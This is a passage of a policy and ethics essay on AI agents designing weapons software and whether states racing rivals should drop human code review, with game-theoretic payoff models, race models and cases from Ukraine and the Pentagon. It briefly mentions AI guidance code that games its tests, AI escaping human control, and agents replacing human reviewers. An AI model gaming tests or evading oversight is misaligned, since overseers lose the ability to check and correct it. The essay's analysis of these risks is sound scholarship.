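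| Anyone can copy the design | More groups would own the same weapon, with the same flaws | Only for the copied flaws |
| Fewer people can refuse, leak or testify | A state could more easily hide a weapon it had promised not to build | Partly |

The claims about control are convincing because they concern weapons that don't do what their users intend. Most of the claims about spread fail because additional weapons do harm mainly when someone misuses them.

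Spread still matters. Nobody can perfectly regulate an armed group that ignores the law, which is one reason governments restrict weapons before anyone uses them. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe arms control as covering development, testing and production as well as use, and note that nuclear agreements have eliminated entire classes of weapons.

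Claims about control and claims about spread call for different remedies. If a state makes its engineers review every change to a drone, it may prevent the drone from hitting an ambulance, but a thief can copy a reviewed design as easily as an unreviewed one. People who worry mainly about spread should care more about who can obtain capable models and drone parts than about human review.

### Design and use in the main arguments

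Much of the best-known writing on AI weapons is about how they are used. In a 2024 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry mainly that machines will replace soldiers. Leaders who expect few of their own troops to die may start wars more readily. The researchers think this risk will grow as the weapons improve, even if fewer civilians die in each battle. Their argument applies equally to weapons designed by people and by AI. They want armies to keep a substantial human presence on the battlefield, governments to agree on levels of autonomy, and the public to learn more about what the weapons can do. They come closest to discussing design when they describe how easily software spreads and advise against building large general-purpose models into weapons. They also warn that fewer people may know about secret programs, but they are writing about wars fought with few soldiers, and applying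 the warning to design teams is an inference.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that weapons built on modern AI are hard to interpret, fail abruptly in unfamiliar conditions and can get worse after they enter service. For example, developers might train a weapon on data from many climates but test and adjust it only in Europe. Repeated adjustments could fit it so closely to European conditions that it performs badly in the tropics, even though its training data included them. The paper calls for governments to agree on testing standards through a permanent international forum and to run the tests themselves.

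However, their rules would miss some AI-designed weapons. They propose extra oversight for weapons that need machine learning to function and whose AI helps decide on or carry out an attack. A piloted drone whose guidance code uses no machine learning falls outside the proposal, even if AI agents wrote the code and no person has read it. In their view, performance in realistic conditions also matters more than being able to explain a model, which is close to what defenders of existing reviews say.

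Choussat is the exception, since the AI system in his essay is mainly a designer. But he writes mostly about weapons of mass destruction and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in every field), and drones are one of several examples. He also discusses AI systems that pursue a goal as literally stated but miss its intent, though his concern is AI escaping human control altogether, not a guidance program that games its tests.

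Even the evidence on careless approval tends to come from the use of weapons rather than their design. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that oversight fails when people stay in the process but have no time to scrutinise anything. Its example is officers who approved an AI system's targets in as little as twenty seconds. An engineer who approves a code summary may well behave the same way, but the targeting example doesn't prove it.

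Diplomats have gone slightly further towards addressing design. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, a document from a series of intergovernmental summits, holds humans responsible for the "use and effects" of military AI. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design*, from a commission linked to the summits, calls for legal and ethical compliance to be built in from the earliest stage of development. A later REAIM text that Spain's Foreign Ministry published takes note of the commission's report, a diplomatic formula that does not commit anyone to act on it.

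### Are these old problems made faster?

Critics can accept that these problems are distinct from problems of use but deny that they are new. Engineers have long written code that passed its tests and failed in service. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of faults in software that one person had written and few others understood. Rapid change also predates AI design. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* notes that militaries already tailor cyber weapons to particular targets and modify them often, so lawyers may need to review them repeatedly.

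Human programmers can share blind spots too. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote software to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. In a million tests, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. The critics therefore say that engineers should properly apply the safety standards they already have.

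This is persuasive for several of the claims. Planted flaws, unclear blame and stolen designs all existed before AI agents, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) concede that the need to validate weapons in peacetime is "not new", only harder to meet with modern AI. On these points, people who want new rules have to show that AI makes the problem much worse, not just that it exists.

Speed is different because even a modest increase can defeat the usual safeguard, human review. At fifteen minutes a change, one engineer can review 32 changes in an eight-hour day. The engineer can keep up if agents produce 30 changes a day, but if they produce 40, eight go unread each day and the backlog reaches 240 after 30 working days. The program must then slow the agents, hire more reviewers or release code that nobody has read.

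*The End of Code Review* (2026) accepts this reasoning but concludes that agents should take over review completely, because people who review AI-written code mostly approve whatever looks right. That might be sensible for a shopping website, where a company can notice a mistake and undo it. A weapon's safety, however, would then depend entirely on whether the checking agents fail in different ways from the designing agents, and the evidence on shared errors gives little reason to assume that they do.

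The strongest reason to call unreviewed AI design a new problem is that the designer can be copied. Weapons engineers have sold secrets and changed sides, but each could work in only one place at a time and teach only a few others. A copied model can work for any number of groups at once. If it tends to make a particular mistake, that mistake may appear in weapons from manufacturers that have no connection to each other.

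## The view that rivals will do it anyway, so restraint loses

Some people accept that unreviewed AI design is dangerous and still think their own country should do it. They say that a rival will let AI design its weapons whatever anyone else does, and that a country which waits for human reviewers will lose to one that doesn't. This is the rival argument, and it has four premises. ("We" means whichever state is deciding.)

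- Rivals will use AI to design weapons whatever we do.
- Lacking this capability when a rival has it is worse for us than both sides having it.
- Human review takes time, and the faster side wins wars.
- Our restraint changes nobody else's conduct.

If all four claims are true, a state that keeps human review loses battles because of it and gets nothing in return. It should then drop review wherever review slows the work, even if it expects unreviewed weapons to kill the wrong people occasionally.

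The premises about building and lacking the capability show only that a state should use AI to design weapons, which it could do while still having engineers read the code. The case against human review depends on the premise about speed. The premise about conduct rules out the obvious alternative, a deal in which both sides keep human review. If any premise fails, the others still support a narrower argument.

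| Premise that fails | What is left |
|---|---|
| Rivals will build it anyway | A case for seeking an advantage, which is harder to defend than self-protection |
| Lacking it would be worse | A reason to defend against a rival's AI-designed weapons, but not to copy them |
| Review costs decisive speed | A case for using AI to design weapons while people still review the designs |
| Our restraint changes nobody's conduct | A case for offering mutual restraint before dropping review |

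### American versions of the argument

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress and chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, made an early official version of the argument in 2021, when it advised the US government to oppose a global ban on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission wrote that Russian and Chinese commitments to a ban "likely would be empty ones", so the ban would mostly put pressure on countries that obey international law. It also thought that nobody could check compliance without short-notice access to the code in other countries' weapons, which few states would allow.

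The commission was writing about how finished weapons behave, before AI agents could write much guidance software, and its reasoning doesn't fully apply to designing them. It trusted American weapons because the Pentagon tested and reviewed them rigorously, and it found little evidence that Russia or China did the same. It also warned that competition could push states to field "new and untested systems and algorithms". A government that dropped review to keep up with rivals would give up the safeguard that the commission thought set the United States apart.

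By 2026 the Pentagon was more willing to treat checks as obstacles. In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum dated 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He considered moving too slowly a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. Hegseth didn't define the term or estimate either risk.

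Several of Hegseth's orders affect weapons design. A project called Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". At that pace, engineers could not read much of the code. Hegseth also wants the newest AI models in military use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves testers little time to learn how a new model fails. He lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive requirements that are not set by statute. That power appears to cover Directive 3000.09 and the later rule on human approval of AI-written code, since both are department policy.

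The Pentagon's emphasis on speed predates Hegseth. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes the new AI strategy as the Pentagon's third such strategy in four years.

Defence companies make the argument too. In April 2026 Palantir, which supplies the US military with data and targeting software, published a 22-point summary of a book that its chief executive, Alex Karp, wrote with a colleague. According to the summary, the question is "not whether AI weapons will be built" but who will build them and for what purpose (quoted in DW's *Palantir*, 2026). The summary also warns that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, reads this as aimed at technology workers who object to military projects.

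Google declined to renew its Project Maven contract in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over the work. Palantir has therefore seen one supplier's restraint fail to stop a project. But the two companies were competing for the same government's money, and a rival state may respond to restraint differently. Palantir also earns more when governments accept the argument that rivals will do it anyway.

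Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, cites a scenario in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that he raised it in negotiations with Anthropic, which wanted to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons. The scenario is a fairly good reason to let a finished interceptor act by itself, but not to skip review of its software, which engineers would have written long before the missile was launched.

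The BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats* quotes the 2021 commission's warning that AI will "compress decision time frames". That warning is about the speed of decisions. It doesn't show that the designs themselves have to change quickly, which an argument against human review of designs would need to show.

### Chinese and Russian versions

Chinese military writers reason about the United States in much the same way. In April 2026 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army, cited the use of AI in the American and Israeli campaign against Iran and called a rapid shift to AI in combat "inevitable", and necessary if China is to gain the advantage in future wars (Liu, *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, 2026). *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that Chinese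 military researchers drew a similar lesson and expect advantage to depend less on any single weapon than on the speed, resilience and cost of the whole system around it.

An earlier *PLA Daily* article, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), comes closer to discussing design. Rong and Hu, who both work at China's National Defence University, think AI that matches human intelligence would disrupt warfare above all by speeding up science and technology. They also expect technological gaps between countries to lead some to field immature AI weapons. An editor's afterword closely resembles Palantir's summary: "Technological development is unstoppable and no one can halt it." But Rong and Hu also insist that AI stay under human control.

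Chinese officials mostly blame Washington. In March 2026 a reporter asked about American plans for AI hacking tools, which someone familiar with the Pentagon's thinking had called "a response to what's coming out of China". Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied that the United States had long been the main source of instability in cyberspace (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). Later that month China Daily (2026) reported a defence ministry spokesman's warning that unrestricted military use of AI could let the technology run out of control. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complained that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates American policy debates, but conceded that "no major power wants to fall behind".

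Russia makes the argument less directly. President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", and that nobody should have a monopoly on it. In arms control talks, Russia's case is mainly legal. Reuters (2026) reported that Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding rules on autonomous weapons because they say existing law is enough. In a 2025 statement at the UN, Russia also asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and legitimate defence interests, a phrase any state could use to justify keeping up with a rival.

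Speeches and newspaper commentaries are weak evidence of how any military treats its own code, but they do show what each side hears from the other. An American official can quote *PLA Daily*, and a Chinese officer can quote Hegseth, as a reason to hurry.

### The security dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma

Political scientists call this kind of spiral a security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950. A state takes steps to protect itself, those steps make its rival less safe, and the rival's response leaves both no safer. This can happen even if neither state wants a war. Suppose the United States stops reviewing its drone code purely so that its troops can respond faster to new Chinese jamming. Chinese planners notice the quicker updates, can't be sure what Washington intends, and stop reviewing their own code. American officials then cite China's decision as proof that they were right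 to stop reviewing theirs.

Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Rong and Hu fear that AI will favour attack so strongly that striking first becomes the best defence, and they warn of "new security dilemmas". Defensive and offensive software is also hard to tell apart, because the same guidance code can serve a drone that defends a base or one that attacks it.

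A drone looks the same whether or not a person has reviewed its code. A cautious planner may therefore assume that a rival has dropped human review even when it hasn't.

The prisoner's dilemma explains how both sides could drop review even though both would be better off keeping it. The name comes from a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept quiet. In the matrix below, dropping review corresponds to confessing. The illustrative numbers show how good each outcome is for us.

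| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **We keep review** | 3 | 0 |
| **We drop review** | 4 | 2 |

We score 4 if only we drop review, because we can then update our weapons faster than the rival. We score 3 if both sides keep it, because neither is faster and people on both sides understand their weapons. We score 2 if both drop it, because neither is faster but both field weapons that nobody has examined. We score 0 if only the rival drops it, because the rival then outpaces us.

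If the rival keeps human review, we get a payoff of 3 by keeping ours and 4 by dropping it. If the rival drops review, we get 0 by keeping ours and 2 by dropping it. We do better by dropping review in both cases, and a rival with the same payoffs will reason the same way. Both sides therefore drop review and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had kept it.

Being unsure about the rival doesn't change the answer. If the rival drops review with probability *p*, the average payoffs are:

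- keeping review: 3(1 − *p*)
- dropping review: 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p*

Dropping review is better by 1 + *p* points, where *p* is the probability that the rival drops it. The gain is 2 points if the rival is certain to drop review and 1 point if it is certain to keep it, so the calculation favours dropping review even without the premise that rivals will do it anyway. That premise matters more for justifying the choice, because a state that drops review while its rival keeps it can hardly claim self-defence.

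The conclusion depends much more on the premise that our restraint changes nobody's conduct, which the calculation above assumes. If instead the rival always drops review when we do, but keeps it with probability *q* when we keep ours, then dropping review is worth 2 and keeping it is worth 3*q*, so we should keep it whenever *q* is above two-thirds. That threshold depends on invented numbers. But with any payoffs in this order, restraint is the better choice if the rival is likely enough to match it. A rival might match it because of an agreement it can check, or because both sides expect to face the same choice every year.

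The payoff of 0 for keeping review when the rival drops it depends on the premises about speed and about lacking the capability. If review delayed us very little, or if the rival's unreviewed weapons often failed, that payoff might be 2.5, and we would do better to keep review even against a rival that had dropped it. We might still be tempted to drop review against a rival that kept it, unless our own unreviewed weapons also failed often enough to reduce the payoff of 4 to below 3.

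NSCAI used the prisoner's dilemma to argue that the United States, Russia and China should declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Nobody could verify such declarations, but the commission thought they could still help, because states that trust each other's restraint have less incentive to build risky systems themselves. The matrix supports this argument only in part. If we are certain that the rival will keep human review, our gain from dropping it falls from 2 points to 1 but doesn't disappear. It disappears only if leaders would rather share a limit than be alone in breaking it. That preference is plausible for nuclear launch but less obvious for drone software.

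### How quickly designs go out of date in Ukraine

The strongest support for the premise about speed comes from the war in Ukraine. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, describes a war that now depends less on territory than on rapid innovation and adaptation by both sides. In the summer of 2025, the drone analyst Samuel Bendett estimated that the two armies were developing new drones and defences in cycles of two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers, and also describes cycles that last weeks.

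Jamming accounts for much of this pace. In 2023 the radio links of small attack drones worked mainly on two frequency bands. Over the next two years they spread across a much wider range, and Molloy reports that jammers along the front still can't cover all of it. Wiggins (2026) explains that some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable back to the operator, which makes them immune to radio jamming.

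Fog gave Russia an advantage for about two months in late 2025. Most Ukrainian drones carried ordinary daylight cameras, and from October Russian armoured vehicles advanced under thick fog that those cameras couldn't see through. Ukrainian units responded by fitting thermal cameras to many of their drones. CEPA cites figures from the Institute for the Study of War, another think tank, which show average Russian gains peaking at about 27 square miles a day on 1 and 2 December and falling to about 4 by the end of the year. The thermal cameras were probably not the only cause of that fall.

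CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes a longer contest over the Geran, Russia's version of an Iranian long-range attack drone. The Geran navigates partly by satellite signals, which Ukraine jams, so Russia kept replacing the antenna that resists the jamming. Adding receiving elements to the antenna lets it withstand more sources of interference. The Geran's antenna had four elements in 2023, eight by January 2025 and sixteen by March 2025. A different sixteen-element design appeared about three months later. On 15 October 2025, Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran whose receiver a Russian factory had installed a week earlier.

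CEPA puts the American development cycle at three or four years. Even if each generation of jamming lasted three months, a dozen could pass while a drone spent three years in development. People who make the rival argument can add that delays kill people, as when the fix for the Patriot missile system reached Dhahran a day late.

But some changes in the Ukraine war take longer than a few weeks, and a working idea can take more than a year to reach every drone. Ukraine intercepted 77 percent of Russia's Geran drones in February 2024 and 97 percent in May, and a Russian technical report apparently blamed a flaw in the layout of an antenna. The first recorded Geran with a better layout dates from January 2025. In November 2023 a Geran flew with a mobile phone modem taped to its tail to report its position, but Russia did not make a version of this standard equipment until early 2025.

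The war in Ukraine is also better evidence against slow procurement than against human review. CSIS attributes American manufacturers' inability to match the Russian pace to the use of a single main contractor for each weapon, caution about commercial parts, and formal proposals for every change to a fielded system. It doesn't list code review as a cause, and it says most of the practices it does list "exist for defensible reasons". A government could remove months of paperwork and still have an engineer examine each change to the guidance software.

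Whether that would be fast enough depends on how long a design stays useful. A two-day human review uses up about 2 percent of a design's useful life if the enemy needs 90 days to counter it, 14 percent if the enemy needs two weeks, and two-thirds if AI agents on both sides eventually shorten the cycle to three days. The last case supports the premise about speed best, because human reading becomes the slowest step once agents have removed the other delays. It is still a forecast, since people made most of the changes in Ukraine and the shortest cycle in Bendett's estimate was two weeks.

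### Not being last, and accepting no limits

The weak form of the rival argument is that a state shouldn't be the last to have a capability its rivals are building. The strong form is that a state shouldn't accept any limits on how it builds or uses that capability. People sometimes defend the strong form with evidence for the weak one.

The weak form needs only the premises that rivals will build the capability and that lacking it would be worse. A state could accept both and still exercise a good deal of restraint. It could let AI agents write its drone software but require engineers to read every safety-critical change, and train more reviewers so that the work doesn't pile up. It could also plan for a shorter review in an emergency, much as the Pentagon's directive lets officials waive the senior review of autonomous weapons.

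The 2021 commission accepted the weak form of the argument. It opposed a ban but supported rigorous testing, talks with Russia and China, and research into how to verify future agreements. It was also open to regulating specific types of weapon if other states could check compliance. *PLA Daily* took a similar position in April 2026, when it urged the Chinese military to hurry but kept the principle of a "human-in-the-loop". Michael is impatient with Anthropic's limits, but he says that the Pentagon is working out different levels of autonomy for different levels of risk.

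Hegseth's strategy comes closest to the strong form of the argument. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and he wants AI models without usage policies that might limit lawful military work. But he still works within the law, and his board can't waive a statute. Eight months after he wrote that speed wins, his department required a human to approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions. The rule exempts prototypes, but it still suggests that the Pentagon thinks some review points are worth the delay.

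To get from the weak form to the strong one, a state has to show that checking its weapons would harm it more than the failures that checking would prevent. A rival's decision to stop checking isn't enough to show this. The strong form also justifies too much. A rival could gain a few minutes by letting AI launch its nuclear weapons, and the same four premises would then justify every other nuclear state doing the same. The 2021 commission expected Russia and China to break a ban on autonomous weapons, but it still wanted humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

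## The view that restraint is worth it even when rivals race

People who defend restraint usually accept that a rival may let AI design weapons without human review, but they deny that their own country should therefore do the same. Some want to ban military AI altogether, some want limits that bind both sides, and some only want their own country to keep reviewing its own weapons. These proposals depend on different assumptions about rivals, so an objection that refutes one may not refute another.

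### Three kinds of restraint

The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which has campaigned against war since 1915, makes the strongest demand. Acheson (2025), in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Artificial Intelligence*, calls a ban on military AI "the only responsible path". The submission asks each state to give up military AI under national law while also pursuing a global ban, so one state's restraint would not depend on another's. Acheson argues that machines lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from firing, and that remote weapons make war cheaper for rich countries and more dangerous for poor ones. Acheson also thinks companies profit too much from military AI for regulation to contain it.

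This ban would cover a drone whose guidance software AI agents had written, even if engineers had read every line. Acheson's reasons mostly concern how armies use AI, so they do little to show that unreviewed design is worse than reviewed design. Acheson writes much more about the companies that profit from an arms race than about what a country should do when an armed neighbour refuses to join the ban.

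Supporters of reciprocal limits would give up an advantage only if rivals give it up too, usually under a treaty. Fujimoto and Benz, who support arms control for military AI, tend toward this view. A treaty on design might require every party to have a person approve changes to guidance software. A state could leave the treaty if others cheated, but it would first have to detect the cheating.

A state can also keep human review solely for its own safety, because unreviewed weapons may kill its own soldiers or fail when it needs them. It can do this without a treaty or trust in its rivals, and still let AI agents write all the code. The Pentagon's September 2026 rule on AI-written changes is a partial example, since it applies whatever China does. The argument from rival states is weakest against this kind of restraint, because the case for restraint also rests on the national interest.

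### The cost of weapons that fail

The payoff matrix for the rival argument mostly left out failures in which unreviewed weapons harm the side using them. Here *f* is the average loss from these failures, for example when drones attack friendly troops or an enemy finds a flaw that disables them all. Only a side that drops review loses *f*. The numbers are still illustrative.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
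|---|---|---|
| **We keep review** | 3 | 0 |
| **We drop review** | 4 − *f* | 2 − *f* |

If the rival keeps review, we get 3 by keeping ours and 4 − *f* by dropping it, so we should keep it when *f* is above 1. If the rival drops review, we get 0 by keeping ours and 2 − *f* by dropping it, so we should keep it when *f* is above 2. The best choice therefore depends on *f*:

- Below 1, we do better by dropping review whatever the rival does.
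- Between 1 and 2, we do better by matching the rival.
- Above 2, we do better by keeping review whatever the rival does.

The lower threshold is what we gain by getting ahead of a careful rival, and the upper threshold is what we lose by falling behind a careless rival. A government that prefers other numbers can use them in the same two comparisons.

Failures still do damage when *f* is below the lower threshold. If *f* is 0.9, both sides drop review and get 1.1 each, when they could each have had 3. A treaty would be worth more to them than if *f* were zero, but each would still be tempted to cheat on it.

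Between the thresholds, both sides keeping review is stable, and so is both sides dropping it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) call this kind of problem a trust dilemma, and argue that a race to superintelligence is one, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. If the rival drops review with probability *p*, keeping ours is better when *f* is greater than 1 + *p*. At *f* = 1.5, we should keep review only if we think the rival will probably keep its own.

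When *f* is above 2, we don't need to trust anyone, but we may still lose because the two sides can have different values of *f*. A rival that cares little about its own soldiers might have an *f* of 0.5 while ours is 2.5. It would drop review and get 3.5. We would keep review and get 0, and our only worse outcome would be the −0.5 we would get by dropping review too.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar lopsided outcome in a model of two states that choose whether to pause work on superintelligence. Both states race if the harm from losing control is low, and both pause if it is high enough. At some levels in between, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

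### What it would take to know *f*

No public estimate of *f* seems to exist for any weapon. Roughly, it is the product of three numbers:

*f* = (extra dangerous flaws without review) × (chance that each causes a failure) × (cost of a failure)

Suppose that dropping review lets two extra dangerous flaws a year into a fleet of drones, and that each has a 10 percent chance of causing a serious failure. Suppose also that the harm from a failure is five times the benefit of a year's lead over a careful rival. Then *f* is 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 1, which is the lower threshold.

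Testers could estimate the number of extra flaws, *f*, by planting flaws in AI-written guidance software and comparing how many reach release with and without human reviewers. Only flaws that reviewers catch and automated tests miss count towards *f*, so it is zero if reviewers catch nothing, even if the weapons are badly flawed.

Estimates of the chance of failure have to come from combat or realistic trials, because an enemy looks for the conditions that trigger a flaw. Failures may also happen all at once, since every drone in a fleet can run the same code. An average failure rate doesn't reflect this risk. An army can cope with losing one drone in a hundred every day, but it might lose the war if the whole fleet failed on the day of an invasion.

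How bad a failure is depends partly on values. A government that cares about foreign civilians will set a higher *f* than one that counts only its own troops. Officials must also decide how much speed is worth, because *f* is meaningful only relative to the advantage of being faster.

Even a reliable estimate might not change what people do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a simplified race in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely and move one and a half. The unsafe choice also had a higher immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. That risk could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

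Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. They chose it more often after their opponent had just done so, and falling behind also seemed to encourage it. The researchers had not planned this part of the analysis, and people playing a game may not behave as defence ministries do. But the setback, much like *f*, fell only on the player who took the risk, and the opponent's last move still predicted players' choices better than the size of the risk did.

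### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of how a race erodes safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions.

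The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The number *e*, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning, rather than letting an equally careful rival win, is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

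*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this value exceeds 1, teams take full precautions. With *μ* = 2 and maximum enmity, two teams take full precautions, but five teams settle on a safety level of 0.4, and 60 percent of their races end in disaster. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so worries less about a disaster if it does, but still gains the same advantage from cutting safety.

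More information usually makes the race more dangerous as well. For the same values of *μ* and *e*, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks with safety to have any chance of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. If two teams know everyone's capability, halving the enmity between them lowers the chance of disaster from 42 to 23 percent. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

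Some of this carries over to weapons design. Human review takes time, so a military that is slightly behind can catch up by reviewing less, and one with a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. The number of competitors may matter too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites another recent model in which dividing an industry among more competitors shifts its resources towards speed.

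Other assumptions in the model fit military AI badly. The model assumes a single race with a single winner, but both sides in Ukraine keep replacing their drones and neither has won for good. It also caps enmity at 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster, but a country fighting for survival may consider defeat worse than a disaster with its own weapons. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, the model also assumes that a disaster affects every competitor equally, and Roussel and colleagues assume the same about superintelligence. When a drone's guidance software fails, most of the harm falls on its owner's troops and on civilians nearby. A careful state therefore avoids much of the danger even if its rival is reckless, which a careful team in the model can't do.

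The result about information could easily mislead a government, because the teams in that model choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that keep adjusting their speed. Both face a risk of disaster that grows as AI capabilities get further ahead of safety. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, they may either race or hold back, and if it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable. The pattern resembles the three ranges of *f*, although here the firms share the risk.

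In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armies also update their weapons repeatedly and watch each other, so this model is probably the better guide to how information affects restraint. It suggests that states that want restraint should reveal more about what they are building. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster progress on safety favours restraint. For weapons, such progress might mean better tools for reviewing code.

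### "If I don't, someone else will"

Some governments and engineers excuse their work by saying that someone else would do it anyway. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his main examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would otherwise take the job. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same.

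Glover thinks the common reply, "What if everyone did that?", fails. The scientist can describe the act as taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and if everyone did only that, the outcome would be no worse. A state that reasoned this way might also disarm because the world would be better if every state did, and then be destroyed because no other state had.

Glover puts more weight on side effects. The scientist could do useful work instead, and refusing on principle might make weapons research a little less respectable. Some side effects, which Glover calls spirals, build on themselves, as in a run on a currency, where each person who stops buying makes others less willing to buy. Spirals matter between states because each government that drops human review gives others a reason to follow.

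He also argues that a tiny share of a large harm still counts. In his example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together the thefts leave them all hungry. People running a program that skips the review of one small change, and then another, could make the same excuse as the bandits, that no single act does noticeable harm.

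When the side effects are too weak, Glover accepts the excuse. He rejects a principle he takes from the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, roughly that evil may enter the world but not through me, because one person's refusal to take part in evil may do great harm to other people. On Glover's view, a state therefore doesn't have to hold back in every case, but it must count its effect on other states' conduct, which the argument from rival states assumes is zero.

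The excuse that someone else will do it anyway also works better for a scientist or a company than for a state. When Google gave up its Project Maven contract, Palantir did the work for the same customer. But a rival's unreviewed drones don't replace a state's own, so if one state keeps reviewing its drones, the world has one unreviewed arsenal instead of two. The state may still have a good argument from self-defence, but it can't claim that its choice makes no difference.

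Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, considers governments that sell weapons to oppressive regimes and say that others would have sold them anyway. To know that a sale makes no difference, a government would have to know what other suppliers would have provided, how much, when and at what price. A government that expects its rival to drop human review would similarly need to know which weapons the rival will stop reviewing, how soon, and whether the rival would have done so without its example.

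Christensen also thinks that such sales harm the victims when they reasonably conclude that the seller didn't care what happened to them. People living under drones might feel this about an army that hadn't bothered to review the drones' software. This harm is real but small compared with the harm of being hit by a drone.

Philosophers also disagree about what individual engineers should do. Forge (2004), in *The Morality of weapons research*, allowed weapons research if there was a strong assurance that the results would be used only as a just means in a just cause. An engineer who hasn't examined a design can hardly give that assurance. In Galliott and Forge (2021), *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Forge argues that a moral person does no weapons research. Galliott replies that a blanket prohibition on AI in weapons lacks nuance and would have unintended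 consequences.

### Just preparation for war

Just war theory traditionally covers when a state may go to war and how it may fight. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, extend it to how a state prepares for war. They think a state may develop AI-enabled weapons to protect its people, but must test them rigorously and review their legality before fielding them. They also think it must develop them in ways that don't frighten other states into fielding untested weapons of their own. On this account, pressure from rivals doesn't excuse a state that skips testing.

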